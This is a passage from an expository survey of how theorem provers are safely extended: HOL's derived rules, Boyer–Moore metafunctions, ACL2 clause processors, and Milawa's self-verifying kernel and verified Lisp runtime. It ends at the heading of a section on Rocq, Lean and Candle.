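Harrison tested this on building binary decision diagrams, a procedure that would gain little from separating out the search or using general theorems. A binary decision diagram represents a formula with true-or-false variables as a branching series of questions ("is p true?", "is q true?") in a fixed order, with identical parts stored only once. Equivalent formulas always have the same diagram, so a formula is true in every case exactly when its diagram shrinks to the single answer "true". Hardware engineers used these diagrams to check circuits. Most of the work goes into building the diagram, and there is no short certificate to check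 afterwards.

Harrison (1995), in *Binary decision diagrams as a HOL Derived Rule*, adapted the procedure to use only primitive inferences. His survey from the same year puts the slowdown at about 40 times, compared with a direct program in Standard ML. Timings that Harrison (1995) posted to the HOL mailing list, in *Re: Difficulties with large terms*, show that this figure depended on a small change to the kernel. For four test circuits, they give these slowdowns relative to the direct program:

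| Nodes in the diagram | With the changed kernel | With the original kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 425 | 54 times | 108 times |
| 1,784 | 87 times | 469 times |
| 5,471 | 50 times | 741 times |
| 11,251 | 43 times | 1,157 times |

The original kernel compared large formulas piece by piece, even when they were identical. Harrison added a quick equality test to two rules, and the running time then grew in proportion to the size of the diagram instead of its square. The test doesn't affect which theorems HOL can prove, but it adds code to the trusted base. Harrison hadn't found a way to limit the slowdown to a constant factor just by programming outside the kernel. A program in C was over 400 times faster than the improved version. Harrison considered a factor of 40 significant but "not outrageously large" for an example he had chosen because it was hard.

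Gordon later handled the diagrams differently, by building a second kernel for them with its own abstract type (Paulson 2022, *BDDs in HOL*). Each value of this type records that a certain diagram represents a certain formula, for a given order of the variables. Only a fixed set of operations can create these values, for example by combining the diagrams for A and B into one for "A and B". A separate mechanism can turn some results into ordinary HOL theorems, with a label showing that they did not come from the usual rules. Gordon used the system to compute the reachable positions in peg solitaire, which took a few hours on a 500 MHz computer. His approach enlarges the trusted base, but only for theorems that carry the label.

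### Arithmetic and the Kepler conjecture

Arithmetic was the one case where Harrison expected primitive inference to be dramatically slower. A processor can add two ordinary-sized numbers in one instruction, but HOL has to derive the answer from theorems about digits. ProofPower, ICL's version of HOL, relaxed the LCF policy here by making the addition of numerals a primitive rule.

The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture was later a severe test of this approach. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Samuel Ferguson and Thomas Hales proved it in 1998 using long computer calculations, which the referees could not fully certify. Hales then organised a project to check a revised proof formally, mostly in HOL Light. The revised proof required nearly a thousand inequalities, each stating that some function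 is negative throughout a box in several dimensions.

Solovyev and Hales (2013), in *Formal Verification of Nonlinear Inequalities with Taylor Interval Approximations*, separated search from inference, much as Harrison had recommended. An ordinary program splits each box into smaller ones until a rough upper bound shows that the function is negative on every piece. HOL Light then follows the record of these splits to prove the inequality. But proving the bounds takes a lot of arithmetic, and the formal version was still about 3,000 times slower than a C++ program. The C++ program took about nine hours for all the inequalities, so HOL Light would have taken years on a single computer.

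Checking the inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time, according to Hales and colleagues, which is manageable if many computers share the work. They checked another part of the proof, a classification of graphs, in Isabelle. The project also used Isabelle's ability to translate definitions into ML, run them directly and accept the results as theorems, which adds the translator to the trusted base. The whole proof was too large for one session of HOL Light, so people had to combine results from several sessions of the two provers, and no kernel checked that they had combined them correctly.

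### Arthan's question

In 1994 Arthan asked whether any natural problem has a reasonably tractable decision procedure (a program that settles every question of a certain kind) but no tractable way of finding proofs in primitive steps. A year later, Harrison thought nobody had answered this convincingly.

If "tractable" only means that the running time does not explode as problems get larger, higher-order logic provides most of an answer. Suppose somebody defines the decision procedure as a function D inside the logic and proves once that whenever D(s) = true, the statement with code s holds. HOL can then compute D(s) by rewriting and, if the result is true, conclude the statement. Each step of the computation takes a limited number of inferences, so finding the proof is slower than running the procedure directly, but not explosively slower. A problem of the kind Arthan asked about would need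 either a procedure that works but that HOL cannot prove correct, or statements whose meaning HOL cannot define. Familiar procedures for tautologies or arithmetic inequalities do not seem to fit either case.

In practice, a large constant-factor slowdown can still be too much, and later experiments have had mixed results. Several used Z3, a fast automatic prover from Microsoft that can output its proofs for another system to check. In *Fast LCF-Style Proof Reconstruction for Z3*, Böhme and Weber found that an LCF-style prover could sometimes check a proof faster than Z3 found it.

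In *Reconstruction of Z3's Bit-Vector Proofs in HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL*, Böhme, Fox and colleagues had more difficulty with bit-vectors, the fixed-length binary numbers that computers use. HOL4, a later version of HOL, checked 73.5% of 4,202 proofs, with a five-minute limit for each. Z3 typically produced a proof 10 to 100 times faster than HOL4 could check it, and HOL4 ran out of time on every proof in one group of sixteen large ones. In some of the other failures, Z3's proof contained an unsound step.

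General theorems worked well as fast extra rules in this experiment, handling 92.5% of more than a million steps of one kind. Much of the time went on a small number of steps for which Z3 had recorded a conclusion but no reasons, so HOL4 had to repeat the search. Böhme and colleagues concluded that Z3 should write more detailed proofs. If they are right, much of the slowdown came from missing information and would have occurred with any checker that required proof of Z3's conclusions.

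Kumar and Weber (2011) used HOL4 to check certificates for true-or-false formulas that contain "for all" and "there exists", and found this "often (but not always) feasible". Their slides for *Validating QBF Validity in HOL4* report that HOL4 was 18 times slower than the solver that produced the certificates, and 16 times slower than a checker without an LCF kernel. Checking in HOL4 also exposed a soundness bug in an earlier version of the solver's own checker.

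Some researchers have given up fully expansive proofs where speed matters most. Lammich's *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* describes a checker for certificates showing that a Boolean formula can never be true. He verified the checker down to low-level code, and it can run alongside the solver with little overhead. None of these experiments produced a clear example of what Arthan was asking about, but they show that a 10- or 100-fold slowdown can make the largest problems infeasible.

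HOL Light has kept its small kernel of ten primitive rules and three axioms, and Debian's *bdd.ml* shows that it still has binary decision diagrams as a derived rule. Isabelle has far more automation than the early LCF systems, yet Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel write in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) that everything in Isabelle rests on Milner's design. In 2015 Gordon thought that perhaps the majority of proof assistants descended from LCF, but that the argument over speed was still unresolved. In one example he gave that favours the critics, HOL programmers had turned the core search methods of the Boyer–Moore prover, which predates LCF, into a tactic. This was the sort of use Milner had in mind, but the tactic could not compete with ACL2, the Boyer–Moore prover's successor, in speed or generality.

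## The Boyer–Moore provers: prove a simplifier correct, then run it

An LCF kernel checks a derived rule's work every time the rule runs. The alternative is to prove once that the rule is correct and then run it unchecked. In 2008 a contributor to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics asked whether a system that has proved that a program outputs only provable formulas can safely accept the program's output without seeing a proof. Davis (2008), in *mechanical theorem metachecking*, replied that he and Jacob Schwartz had published a theorem on this question in 1979. Boyer and Moore (1979), in *Metafunctions*, described a working prover that accepts new procedures this way.

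### Two precursors

Davis and Schwartz complained that LCF could not add really new rules. They had already proposed a verifier that could, in *Correct-Program Technology/Extensibility of Verifiers* (1977). As Boyer and Moore describe the proposal, the verifier represents formulas as constants and describes its own rules of inference in a decidable part of its logic. To add a procedure that transforms formulas, the user proves that, for every input, there is a coded proof that the input and output are equivalent. The verifier then acts as if it had that proof, which is the reflection rule again.

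Davis and Schwartz expected new rules to make important theorems much easier to prove, but admitted that they could not show this formally. They pointed out that adding rules to "cut-free" systems, in which proofs cannot use lemmas, can shorten proofs drastically. Harrison replied that nobody would base a general prover on such a system, so this result doesn't indicate how much new rules would shorten proofs in practice.

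Richard Weyhrauch's FOL, built at Stanford, was perhaps the first running system to use reflection. *Prolegomena to a Theory of Formal Reasoning* (Weyhrauch, 1978) presents it as a contribution to artificial intelligence, a program that could discuss its reasoning with a user. The user declares a vocabulary, states axioms and asks for consequences. The user can also attach a program to a symbol, such as the computer's addition routine to "+", so FOL can calculate a sum without deriving it.

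FOL has a theory, META, about the formulas of another theory. To simplify a formula, FOL turns it into a constant of META, applies a simplifying function there and translates the result back. Attached programs make this fast. But FOL does not check that a program attached to a symbol matches that symbol's axioms, and Harrison notes that a user could attach one that turns 1 + 1 into 1. Boyer and Moore called attachment a "perilous act", acceptable from a careful implementor but not from a careless user.

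### Why cancellation needed a new procedure

Boyer and Moore's prover, later known as Nqthm, searches for proofs automatically, and users guide it mainly by suggesting lemmas. Its logic has no "for all" or "there exists", but users can define functions by recursion and the prover can use induction. It had proved that every number has a unique prime factorisation, from basic axioms with no built-in arithmetic. But it could not reliably cancel a term on both sides of an equation.

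The prover had a law that, for numbers, x + y = x + z holds exactly when y = z. This law applies only if the shared term comes first on both sides, so it does not apply to A + (B + C) = D + (B + E), where the shared term B is in the middle.

There were three conventional remedies. Somebody could edit the prover's code, at the risk of making it unsound. The user could direct the rearrangement by hand, which took thirteen commands for an equation with four terms on each side. Or the user could prove a separate lemma for every arrangement of terms, but no finite list would cover them all. Boyer and Moore added a fourth, which was to write the cancellation procedure as a function in the prover's own logic, have the prover show that it is correct, and install it. They called such a function a metafunction.

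### Quoted terms and their values

Metafunctions work on quoted terms, which are lists of symbols. The quotation of A + B is the list ("PLUS" "A" "B"), which a function in the logic can take apart just as it can subtract 1 from a number. A function on numbers cannot rearrange formulas, because A + B and B + A have the same value and would give it the same input.

A second function, MEANING, connects quoted terms with their values. It takes a quoted term and an assignment, which is a list giving a value to each variable, and follows rules such as these:

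- MEANING("A", a) is the value that the assignment a gives to "A".
- MEANING(("PLUS" s t), a) = MEANING(s, a) + MEANING(t, a).
- MEANING(("EQUAL" s t), a) is true if MEANING(s, a) and MEANING(t, a) are equal, and false otherwise.

If the assignment a gives "A" the value 5 and "B" the value 6, the meaning of ("PLUS" "A" "B") is 11. Boyer and Moore stress that "there is nothing magic or 'meta' about this function", which has an ordinary recursive definition.

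Their cancellation function is called CANCEL. Before installing it, the prover must prove that for every quoted term x and every assignment a,

MEANING(CANCEL(x), a) = MEANING(x, a)

It must also prove that CANCEL(x) is a properly formed quoted term, since the rest of the prover will have to work with it.

### Cancelling a term

Given the quotation of A + (B + C) = D + (B + E), CANCEL does the following:

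1. It lists the terms on each side: A, B, C and D, B, E.
2. It finds the terms the lists share, here only B.
3. It removes the shared terms, leaving A, C and D, E.
4. It builds the quotation of A + C = D + E.

Boyer and Moore's first version of the simplifier removed every copy of a term that appeared on both sides of an equation, even if one side had more copies. It would have turned A + (A + B) = A + C into B = C. But if A is 1, B is 0 and C is 1, the first equation is true and the second is false. The first attempt to prove the simplifier correct exposed the mistake.

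The logic also lets a variable stand for something other than a number, and addition treats any such value as 0. CANCEL therefore cannot simply replace A = A + B with 0 = B. If A is not a number, the original equation is false, because A + B is always a number. The formula that CANCEL returns first checks whether A is a number.

The full definition was about 100 lines long. One of the two men guided the prover to a correctness proof in less than a day, and the proof took about eight minutes of processor time. They suspected the same job might take weeks with a simple proof checker.

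The theorem can now justify any particular cancellation. Let p be the original equation and q the shorter one, with quotations c and d. Let a be the assignment that gives "A" the value A, "B" the value B, and so on. Then:

1. p = MEANING(c, a), by unfolding the definition of MEANING.
2. MEANING(c, a) = MEANING(CANCEL(c), a), by the correctness theorem.
3. CANCEL(c) = d, by calculation.
4. MEANING(d, a) = q, by unfolding the definition again.

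So p = q, and the prover may replace p with q.

The prover does not write out these four lines. Boyer and Moore proved by hand that it always could, so it can skip them and run a compiled version of CANCEL directly on its formulas. They also designed the prover's data structures so that the object representing a formula, placed inside a quotation mark, represents the formula's quotation, which means that moving between the two takes no time. In a test on several hundred theorems, most of them without arithmetic, installing CANCEL slowed the prover by about 0.5%.

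### Why Löb's theorem does not apply

The prover can prove MEANING(c, a) ⇒ p for every formula p that MEANING covers, including false ones, because MEANING describes a formula's value, not whether it has a proof. If p is 0 = 1, for example, MEANING(c, a) unfolds to 0 = 1, and the implication becomes 0 = 1 ⇒ 0 = 1. The similar-looking implication □S ⇒ S can't be proved this way, because the provability predicate □ describes which formulas have proofs, and □(0 = 1) doesn't unfold to 0 = 1.

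The four-line argument also ends with p = q itself, whereas Davis and Schwartz's method would end with "p = q has a proof". The four-line argument therefore needs neither a reflection rule nor the assumption of 1-consistency that makes the rule safe.

A different theorem, which Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s, limits MEANING. A consistent theory of this kind cannot define truth for all its own sentences. If MEANING could evaluate formulas that mention MEANING, the diagonal lemma would give a formula whose value is the opposite of its own value. Boyer and Moore avoid this by making MEANING cover only the other functions in the theory. The result that justifies using CANCEL therefore doesn't extend to formulas about MEANING, such as CANCEL's own correctness theorem. Users can still define new functions without repeating old proofs, because those proofs assume nothing about how MEANING treats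 functions it doesn't yet cover.

The method depends on ordinary consistency. In an inconsistent theory, one could prove that a faulty metafunction always returns properly formed terms. The compiled prover would then treat garbage as a formula, which could result in "the smashing of disk files". Boyer and Moore therefore required correctness proofs to use only definitions and the basic axioms, which they assumed to be consistent. They could instead have checked each result as the program ran, but that would have made the prover somewhat slower.

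### From metafunctions to clause processors

Nqthm's successor ACL2 kept metafunctions and made them more flexible. Boyer, Kaufmann and Moore explain in *Metafunctions in Nqthm and Acl2* that users can define their own version of MEANING, and that a correctness theorem may have conditions. For example, a cancellation function can generate the condition that every term in the two sums is a number. ACL2 cancels terms only if it can prove this condition, so the function no longer needs a special case for A = A + B.

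Harrison wrote in 1995 that users had made little practical use of metafunctions, and that an LCF-style rule could cancel terms quickly enough without them. Boyer and colleagues reported "a good bit of use by very experienced users", but complained that Nqthm could call metafunctions at only a few points in a proof. They also thought that reasoning about values was probably less useful than reasoning about proofs. Reasoning about values did not cover generalisation, for example, which replaces a complicated term with a new variable. The new formula may be false for some values of that variable even where the old one is true, so the two formulas are not always equal. The step is safe because the old formula follows if the new one holds for every value of the variable.

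ACL2 later gained clause processors, which replace a whole goal with a list of new goals. Before using a verified clause processor, the user proves that the old goal holds whenever all the new ones do. This theorem can use different assignments for the old and new goals, which allows generalisation. For many years, metafunctions and clause processors could call ACL2's rewriter, but their correctness proofs could not assume that its answers were right. Since 2012, ACL2 has allowed that assumption for some of its built-in tools.

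Some useful tools, like a fast Boolean solver written in C, cannot be verified by such proofs. ACL2 can still admit one as a trusted clause processor if the user vouches for it. The user must first declare a trust tag, a label that ACL2 prints and records in the certificate of any library that depends on the tool. Like Gordon's labels on theorems from decision diagrams, the tag shows readers what they are relying on, but it is not evidence that the tool is correct.

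*Taxonomy of Approaches to Trusted Extension of Interactive Theorem Provers* lists three grounds for trusting a prover: an LCF-style theorem type, stored proof objects, and a well-specified logic with careful coding. ACL2 relies on the third. It has no small kernel to recheck its simplifier's work, so a verified clause processor has to meet a stricter standard than much of the prover that runs it.

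### The function and the program

The correctness theorem is about CANCEL as a mathematical function, but the prover runs a compiled program. To help close this gap, Boyer and Moore proved by hand nineteen lemmas about how their data structures represent formulas. They still assumed a machine with unlimited memory, and they left readers to prove that the translation of definitions into INTERLISP, the Lisp dialect they used, was correct. INTERLISP's integers had a maximum size and silently wrapped round when a sum exceeded it. Harrison reports that Boyer and Moore wrote an addition routine that would fail instead, and he judged their approach "careful, but informal".

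Later versions of Nqthm used Common Lisp, whose integers can be any size. ACL2 brings the logic and the executed code even closer together, since its logic is built on a subset of Common Lisp and its definitions are programs. The Lisp compiler and runtime are still part of the trusted base.

Harrison argued that a complete solution would have to verify the actual code, using a formal account of the programming language. This would be hardest for the fastest procedures, which often rely on arrays and pointers. In 1992 Konrad Slind proposed a more modest approach for HOL, which was to prove that a new ML program always gives the same result as an existing derived rule, then run the new program without the primitive inferences. But even the official definition of Standard ML did not settle how arithmetic behaves, and implementations differed.

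In *Valid Extensions of Introspective Systems*, Schönegge turned the problem into ordinary software verification. His system contains a program, a partial description of that program, and a table matching symbols in the description to procedures in the code. The system is valid if the description is true of the program. Schönegge proved that a valid system remains valid if the user adds procedures after verifying that they always halt and do what an extended description specifies. He described first experiments with KIV, a program verifier from Karlsruhe, as promising. The theorem doesn't establish that the original program fits its description, so that still has to be checked by other means.

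### Programs that change their own language

Amin's paper, an invited contribution to the 2026 Symposium on Logic in Computer Science, applies the idea of proof before installation to programming languages. From the 1980s, researchers built languages such as 3-LISP and Black in which a program could alter the interpreter running it. These languages were hard to reason about because replacing 1 + 1 with 2, normally a safe step, may change the result if other code can inspect the expression itself. Mitchell Wand proved that in one such setting two expressions are interchangeable only if they are identical except for the names of their bound variables. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, a program whose heuristics produced new heuristics, had a similar problem because nothing ensured that the new ones were sound. Researchers largely turned to safer tools, such as macros.

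Amin argues that these systems became ungovernable because nobody could check each modification, and that checking is now becoming practical. Small trusted checkers support large projects, and language models can write the proof each change needs to pass the check, which Amin calls the "gate". FOL had no such gate for the programs users attached.

The example of numbers acting as multiplication shows that a gate can work for one small interpreter, but not how much effort the proofs would take for an everyday language. A gate that admits only conservative extensions would also reject a change meant to correct a wrong result, because such extensions must preserve the old behaviour. Amin's design allows other policies, but somebody then has to decide what each change must preserve. Amin also leaves open which combinations of system and gate are impossible in principle.

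## Milawa: a checker that replaces itself in ten steps

Unlike Amin's design, Milawa allows its kernel to change. Milawa is a prover in the style of ACL2, built by Jared Davis at the University of Texas. It starts with a checker that accepts only primitive steps. After ten replacements, the checker accepts a whole run of automatic reasoning as a single step. The current checker has to approve each replacement. Jared Davis and Magnus Myreen later used HOL4 to verify the kernel and the software that runs it.

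### The kernel and its four commands

Milawa's logic is a simplified version of ACL2's. Its objects are whole numbers, symbols and ordered pairs, and its functions can also run as programs in a small dialect of Lisp. The kernel is 1,700 lines of this Lisp. The first 800 lines define the original proof checker, called Level 1 in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009). A proof is a tree of steps. Each step names a rule, gives its conclusion, contains the proofs of its premises, and may carry extra information, such as what to substitute for a variable. Level 1 checks every step against its rule. It has about 100 functions, compared with 2,000 for the complete prover, according to *A Verified Runtime for a Verified Theorem Prover* (Myreen and Davis, 2011).

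The rest of the kernel handles four commands:

- "Verify" checks a proof and adds its conclusion to the list of theorems.
- "Def" defines a recursive function, once the user has proved that it always halts. Without this condition a user could define f(x) = 1 + f(x), although Milawa proves that nothing equals one plus itself.
- "Witness" makes up for the lack of "there exists" in the logic. It defines a function that returns an object with a given property, if there is one.
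- "Switch" replaces the proof checker.

The only axioms a user can add are definitions made with "def" and "witness". This guards against somebody adding a false axiom for convenience. Users look for proofs in a separate interface, where they can skip proofs or assume whatever they like, but the kernel receives only the finished proofs.

### The fidelity claim

Suppose a user wants to install a checker called New. The switch command works only if the user has already proved a formula that Davis calls the fidelity claim. In words, it is:

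Whenever New accepts x as a proof of a formula, Level 1 accepts some p as a proof of the same formula.

This is the simulation test, except that the comparison is always with Level 1, however many replacements have come before. The claim also covers every list of axioms and earlier theorems, so it still applies after the user defines more functions.

To express "there is some p", Davis uses the witness command to define a function that returns a Level 1 proof of a given formula, if one exists. The definition gives no method for finding the proof, so the kernel pairs the function with a Lisp program that stops with an error when run.

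For other functions, including New, the kernel creates the mathematical function and the Lisp program from the same definition. Davis and Myreen explain that the user must also enter definitions of "Level 1" that match the kernel's own code exactly, or the kernel stops with an error. Without this check, a user could define Level 1 as a function that accepts everything, which would make the fidelity claim trivial.

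### Avoiding the tower

In *A Trustworthy, Extensible Theorem Prover*, Davis (2007) originally proposed adding the reflection rule to the logic rather than relying on switching. A user with a Level 2 proof of S would run Level 2 on it, use the fidelity claim to derive "S is provable", and then apply the rule to get S.

Under this plan, the logic would have been inconsistent if Level 1 had accepted uses of the rule while "provable" meant "accepted by Level 1". The same problem had led to the tower of provability predicates. An alternative in the proposal, running the new checkers directly, became the switch command.

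After a switch, the kernel runs New on each proof and adds the conclusion to its list of theorems. The kernel's program makes the step from "S is provable" to S, since the logic has no rule for it. Inside the logic, "provable" still means "provable at Level 1".

Stating every claim against Level 1 simplifies the earlier argument about chains of replacements. Level 2's fidelity claim guarantees that whatever Level 2 accepts has a Level 1 proof. This includes Level 3's fidelity claim, so in principle the user could have installed Level 3 directly from Level 1. The same is true of all the later levels, and no formula meaning "provable at Level 2" is needed. As before, this assumes that the original logic is 1-consistent.

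Davis could instead have compared each checker with the one just before it. That would also have been safe, but it would have required defining a new provability predicate for each level and combining ten claims to relate Level 11 to the primitive rules.

### One derived rule in full

Level 1 has no rule for getting from "A or B" to "B or A". It does have the axiom scheme "(not A) or A", and a rule called cut, which infers "B or C" from "A or B" and "(not A) or C". These are enough to derive the missing rule:

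1. A or B, the premise.
2. (not A) or A, by the axiom scheme.
3. B or A, by cut from lines 1 and 2, with A for C.

Davis turns this derivation into a builder, a function that takes a proof of "A or B" and returns a complete Level 1 proof of "B or A". In HOL, a derived rule would do the same job. But HOL's derived rules are ML programs outside the logic, whereas Milawa's builders are functions in the logic, so Milawa can prove theorems about them. Davis proves three about this one, for any x that has the structure of a proof and a conclusion of the form "A or B":

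- Well typed: the builder's output also has the structure of a proof.
- Relevant: the output's conclusion is "B or A".
- Faithful: if Level 1 accepts x, it also accepts the output.

The builder calls two simpler builders, one for the axiom scheme and one for cut, each with its own three theorems. To prove the new builder faithful, assume that Level 1 accepts x. It accepts the proof of "(not A) or A" because the scheme's builder is faithful, and it accepts the combined proof because the cut builder is faithful. Because this argument doesn't depend on how the simpler builders work, a builder that produces thousands of steps is as easy to reason about as one that produces two, and Davis could later shorten a builder's derivation without redoing the proofs that relied on it.

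Level 2 accepts "B or A" from "A or B" as a single step. Its code checks only that the step has one premise and that the conclusion is that premise with its two sides exchanged, and it doesn't call the builder.

Davis uses the builder to prove the fidelity claim. Suppose the premise "A or B" has a Level 1 proof p. Applying the builder to p gives a Level 1 proof of the conclusion, "B or A". Davis makes the same argument for each new kind of step, then extends it to whole proofs by induction on the tree. Moore points out in *Milawa* that nobody has to generate the low-level proof, because Davis has proved that it exists.

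Each builder provides the kind of translation into the old rules that Artemov recommends. The switch command requires only a proof that low-level proofs exist, so Davis's method provides more than is needed by the kernel. Someone who distrusted a Level 2 proof could use the builders to expand it and check the result with Level 1, if the result was small enough.

### From Level 1 to Level 11

Davis first worked out the whole proof in ACL2, using about 2,700 definitions and 11,600 lemmas. He used this version only as a plan, so Milawa's correctness does not depend on ACL2. He then repeated the proof in Milawa's own interface and used the builders to produce proofs that the kernel could check. He calls the prover "self-verifying" because Milawa found the proof of its own fidelity. The simple kernel still had to check that proof, since a faulty prover could wrongly accept a proof of its own fidelity.

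The original plan was to give Level 1 a proof about the complete prover. Even after Davis had made the builders more efficient, the proof was far too large for his computers. Small choices greatly affected proof size. An early version of one tool needed over 790 million pairs (or "conses", the units from which Lisp builds its data) to prove that the second Fibonacci number, in Davis's numbering, is 2. A revised version needed 35,000.

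At first it was unclear whether even one replacement would be practical. For the 2007 proposal, Davis verified a checker with a single new rule, which derives "B or A" from "A or B" and saves one step per use. The proof, including its lemmas, took up 1.9 gigabytes, and one machine needed 7.6 hours to check it. Most of it was general groundwork about lists, formulas and proofs that later levels could reuse. The eventual Level 2 had 26 new rules, one of which replaces 126 primitive steps, but its proofs took up only 1.7 gigabytes.

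Each level accepts all the steps of the levels below it, along with some new ones. The table gives the size, in billions of pairs, of the proofs that Davis used to reach each level. For each level, the checker one level below checked all of these proofs.

| Level | New kinds of step | Size of proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Simple rules about "or" and "not" | 18.4 |
| 3 | Rules about equality and basic functions | 8.0 |
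| 4 | Groundwork for case splitting and rewriting | 19.1 |
| 5 | Records of how assumptions make two terms equivalent | 9.3 |
| 6 | The core of case splitting | 3.3 |
| 7 | The full case-splitting tactic | 0.9 |
| 8 | Records of rewriting | 6.8 |
| 9 | Rewriting with unconditional rules, without a record | 1.5 |
| 10 | Rewriting with conditional rules, without a record | 60.6 |
| 11 | Any sequence of tactics | 2.7 |

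The Level 2 figure includes the general groundwork. All these sizes count a repeated part every time it occurs, but the files store it only once, so a highly repetitive proof can be much smaller on disk.

Davis chose the new rules by hand. He made the interface report how much each tactic contributed to the size of a proof, then looked for rules that would shorten later proofs but were simple enough for the current checker to verify. From Level 3 onwards, some rules depend on earlier theorems, such as the theorem that everything equals itself. The fidelity claim covers every possible list of theorems, and if a list leaves this one out, Level 1 might be unable to prove the conclusion of a rule that depends on it. The Level 3 checker therefore confirms at the start of each proof that the theorems it needs are on the list.

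Verifying the rewriter took several levels because it is the most complicated part of the prover. Davis wrote a slow version that records each step it takes, and proved that these records can be turned into Level 1 proofs. Level 8 accepts the records themselves as proofs. He then proved that a fast version, which keeps no record, always gives the same answer as the slow one. From Level 9, the checker can run a fast rewriter and accept the result.

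At Level 11, a proof can be little more than a list of tactics and the goals they produced. The checker reruns the tactics to confirm that they reduce each goal as stated. Davis and Myreen acknowledge that this "so-called 'proof checker' is really a theorem prover".

The process needed human judgement as well as computing power. At Level 6, one attempt to prove the case-splitting algorithm correct reached 78 billion pairs. Davis noticed that the proof kept repeating the same division into cases. He moved the division into a new function that the prover could treat as a unit, and the proof shrank to 0.76 billion pairs. At Level 10, the proof of one lemma about the fast rewriter took 19.6 billion pairs, even after he had reduced it from 241 billion. But it was so repetitive that it needed only 110 megabytes on disk, and the kernel could check it in under 20 minutes.

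To measure what the levels achieved, Davis built proofs of two lemmas at every level. One lemma is about a rule for chaining "if and only if" statements. The other is about Milawa's evaluator, which works out, for example, that the factorial of 5 is 120. Sizes are in millions of pairs and checking times are in seconds.

| Level | "If and only if": size | Time | Evaluator: size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
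| 1 | 3,681 | 11,440 | over 25,000 (unfinished) | – |
| 2 | 441 | 2,968 | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | 234 | 914 | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | 62 | 433 | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | 53 | 408 | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 6 | 38 | 342 | 426 | 2,737 |
| 7 | 36 | 332 | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | 76 | 50 | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | 76 | 50 | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 12.8 | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | 0.8 | 12.6 | 27 | 163 |

Checking the "if and only if" lemma took more than three hours at Level 1 and less than 13 seconds at Level 11. The computer ran out of its 32 gigabytes of memory while building a Level 1 proof for the evaluator. The evaluator's Level 2 proof took almost nine hours to check, compared with less than three minutes at Level 11.

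A smaller proof is not always faster to check. Between Levels 7 and 8, the "if and only if" proof doubled in size but became more than six times faster to check. Other people may have been using the machine during these tests, so the small increases in time at Levels 5 and 10 may be noise. The tests also covered only two lemmas, which can't represent all proofs. Davis warns that the gain at each level depends on the theorem, since faster case splitting, for example, does little for a proof that is mostly rewriting.

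The complete sequence has 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems, and its proofs take up 8.4 gigabytes. Davis checked all the proofs on three machines to guard against hardware and software errors. His slides for *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (2009) give times of 13.8 hours on his home computer, 19.8 on a laptop and 31.2 on a server.

### Verifying the kernel in HOL4

At this point, trusting Level 11 still required trusting Level 1, the rest of the kernel and the Lisp system that ran them. In his thesis, Davis defended the logic and the kernel with ordinary written arguments. Davis and Myreen later replaced these with proofs in HOL4 and extended the verification to the machine code.

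They began by defining in HOL4 what makes a Milawa formula true. By Tarski's theorem, Milawa could not define truth for all its own formulas, but HOL4 can because its logic is more expressive. They then proved that each of Milawa's 13 rules of inference derives only true formulas from true formulas, so everything Milawa's logic proves is true.

Next they proved that the kernel's code follows the logic. Since the kernel can change its checker while it runs, they had to show that whatever the current checker accepts is always derivable by Milawa's rules. Level 1 meets this condition. When a user installs New, the current checker has already accepted the fidelity claim, so the claim is derivable and, since the logic is sound, true. Any formula that New accepts therefore has a Level 1 proof, so New meets the condition too.

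This argument applies to any checker a user may install, including ones nobody has written yet, provided the kernel has accepted the checker's fidelity claims. By itself, it doesn't show that Davis's Level 11 is correct. The evidence that the kernel accepted the claims for Level 11 comes from its run through the bootstrapping proofs. *MILAWA*, a page in the ACL2 manual, credits the correctness of the full prover to the two results together.

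The internal proofs only compare checkers with one another, so they would have offered no protection if Milawa's logic had been like the theory T described earlier, which is consistent but approves any checker. The soundness proof in HOL4 rules this out by establishing the 1-consistency that the switch command relies on and that Milawa cannot prove about itself. Relying on this proof means trusting HOL4 and its stronger logic.

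The remaining part was the Lisp system, which had to be able to compile a new checker while the program was running. Existing systems that could do this were too large to verify, and an earlier verified Lisp interpreter was too slow and couldn't use enough memory. Davis and Myreen therefore built Jitawa, which has 8,200 lines of machine code for ordinary 64-bit processors. Most of the code came from tools that generate machine code along with a proof that it is correct. Jitawa cannot handle numbers of 2³⁰ (about a billion) or more, but it stops with an error message rather than silently giving a wrong answer as INTERLISP did.

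Jitawa took five days to run the bootstrapping, about eight times as long as a leading Common Lisp system. The input was a single 4-gigabyte file.

The final theorem combines these results to show that, for any input, the kernel running on Jitawa either finishes or stops with an error message, and every theorem it prints is true. New checkers have no access to the print command, so they cannot print a false theorem directly. The final theorem would also hold if Jitawa always stopped with an error, but the successful five-day run shows that it doesn't.

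The HOL4 work found no way to prove a false statement in Milawa, but it revealed two small mistakes in the kernel. One was a harmless omission from a table of functions. The other let the kernel accept definitions with badly formed parameter lists, which could have caused unpredictable behaviour on an ordinary Lisp system. Both mistakes appear in the main text of Davis's thesis, and "many careful people" had read the text and the code without noticing them. Readers can therefore miss mistakes even in a kernel that is short enough to check by reading, as Barendregt recommends, and that was written to be obviously correct, as Davis's was.

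### What remains trusted

Davis and Myreen list several things that could still be wrong. HOL4 might have a bug, or the ML system or hardware it ran on might have produced an error. The definition of truth for Milawa formulas might not be the intended one. Their processor model covers only the instructions Jitawa needs, and they tested the 64-bit version less thoroughly than the 32-bit version it came from. A real processor might differ from the model. Jitawa depends on the operating system to read input, write output and keep other programs out of its memory. It also depends on a short unverified program in C and assembly language, which sets up the memory before the verified code starts.

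Anyone who runs a simple independent checker also has to trust an operating system, a compiler or runtime, and the hardware. Milawa's verification, however, covers the runtime.

The work on Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years. Davis and Myreen expected a mainstream prover to be much harder to verify in this way. ACL2 has a much larger kernel that is only loosely related to its logic, and HOL4 and HOL Light have stronger logics and run on complex ML systems. Milawa's logic is weak enough for HOL4 to prove it sound directly, and its functions correspond closely to Lisp programs, which made the switch command simple to implement.

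## Rocq, Lean and Candle: letting the kernel run programs

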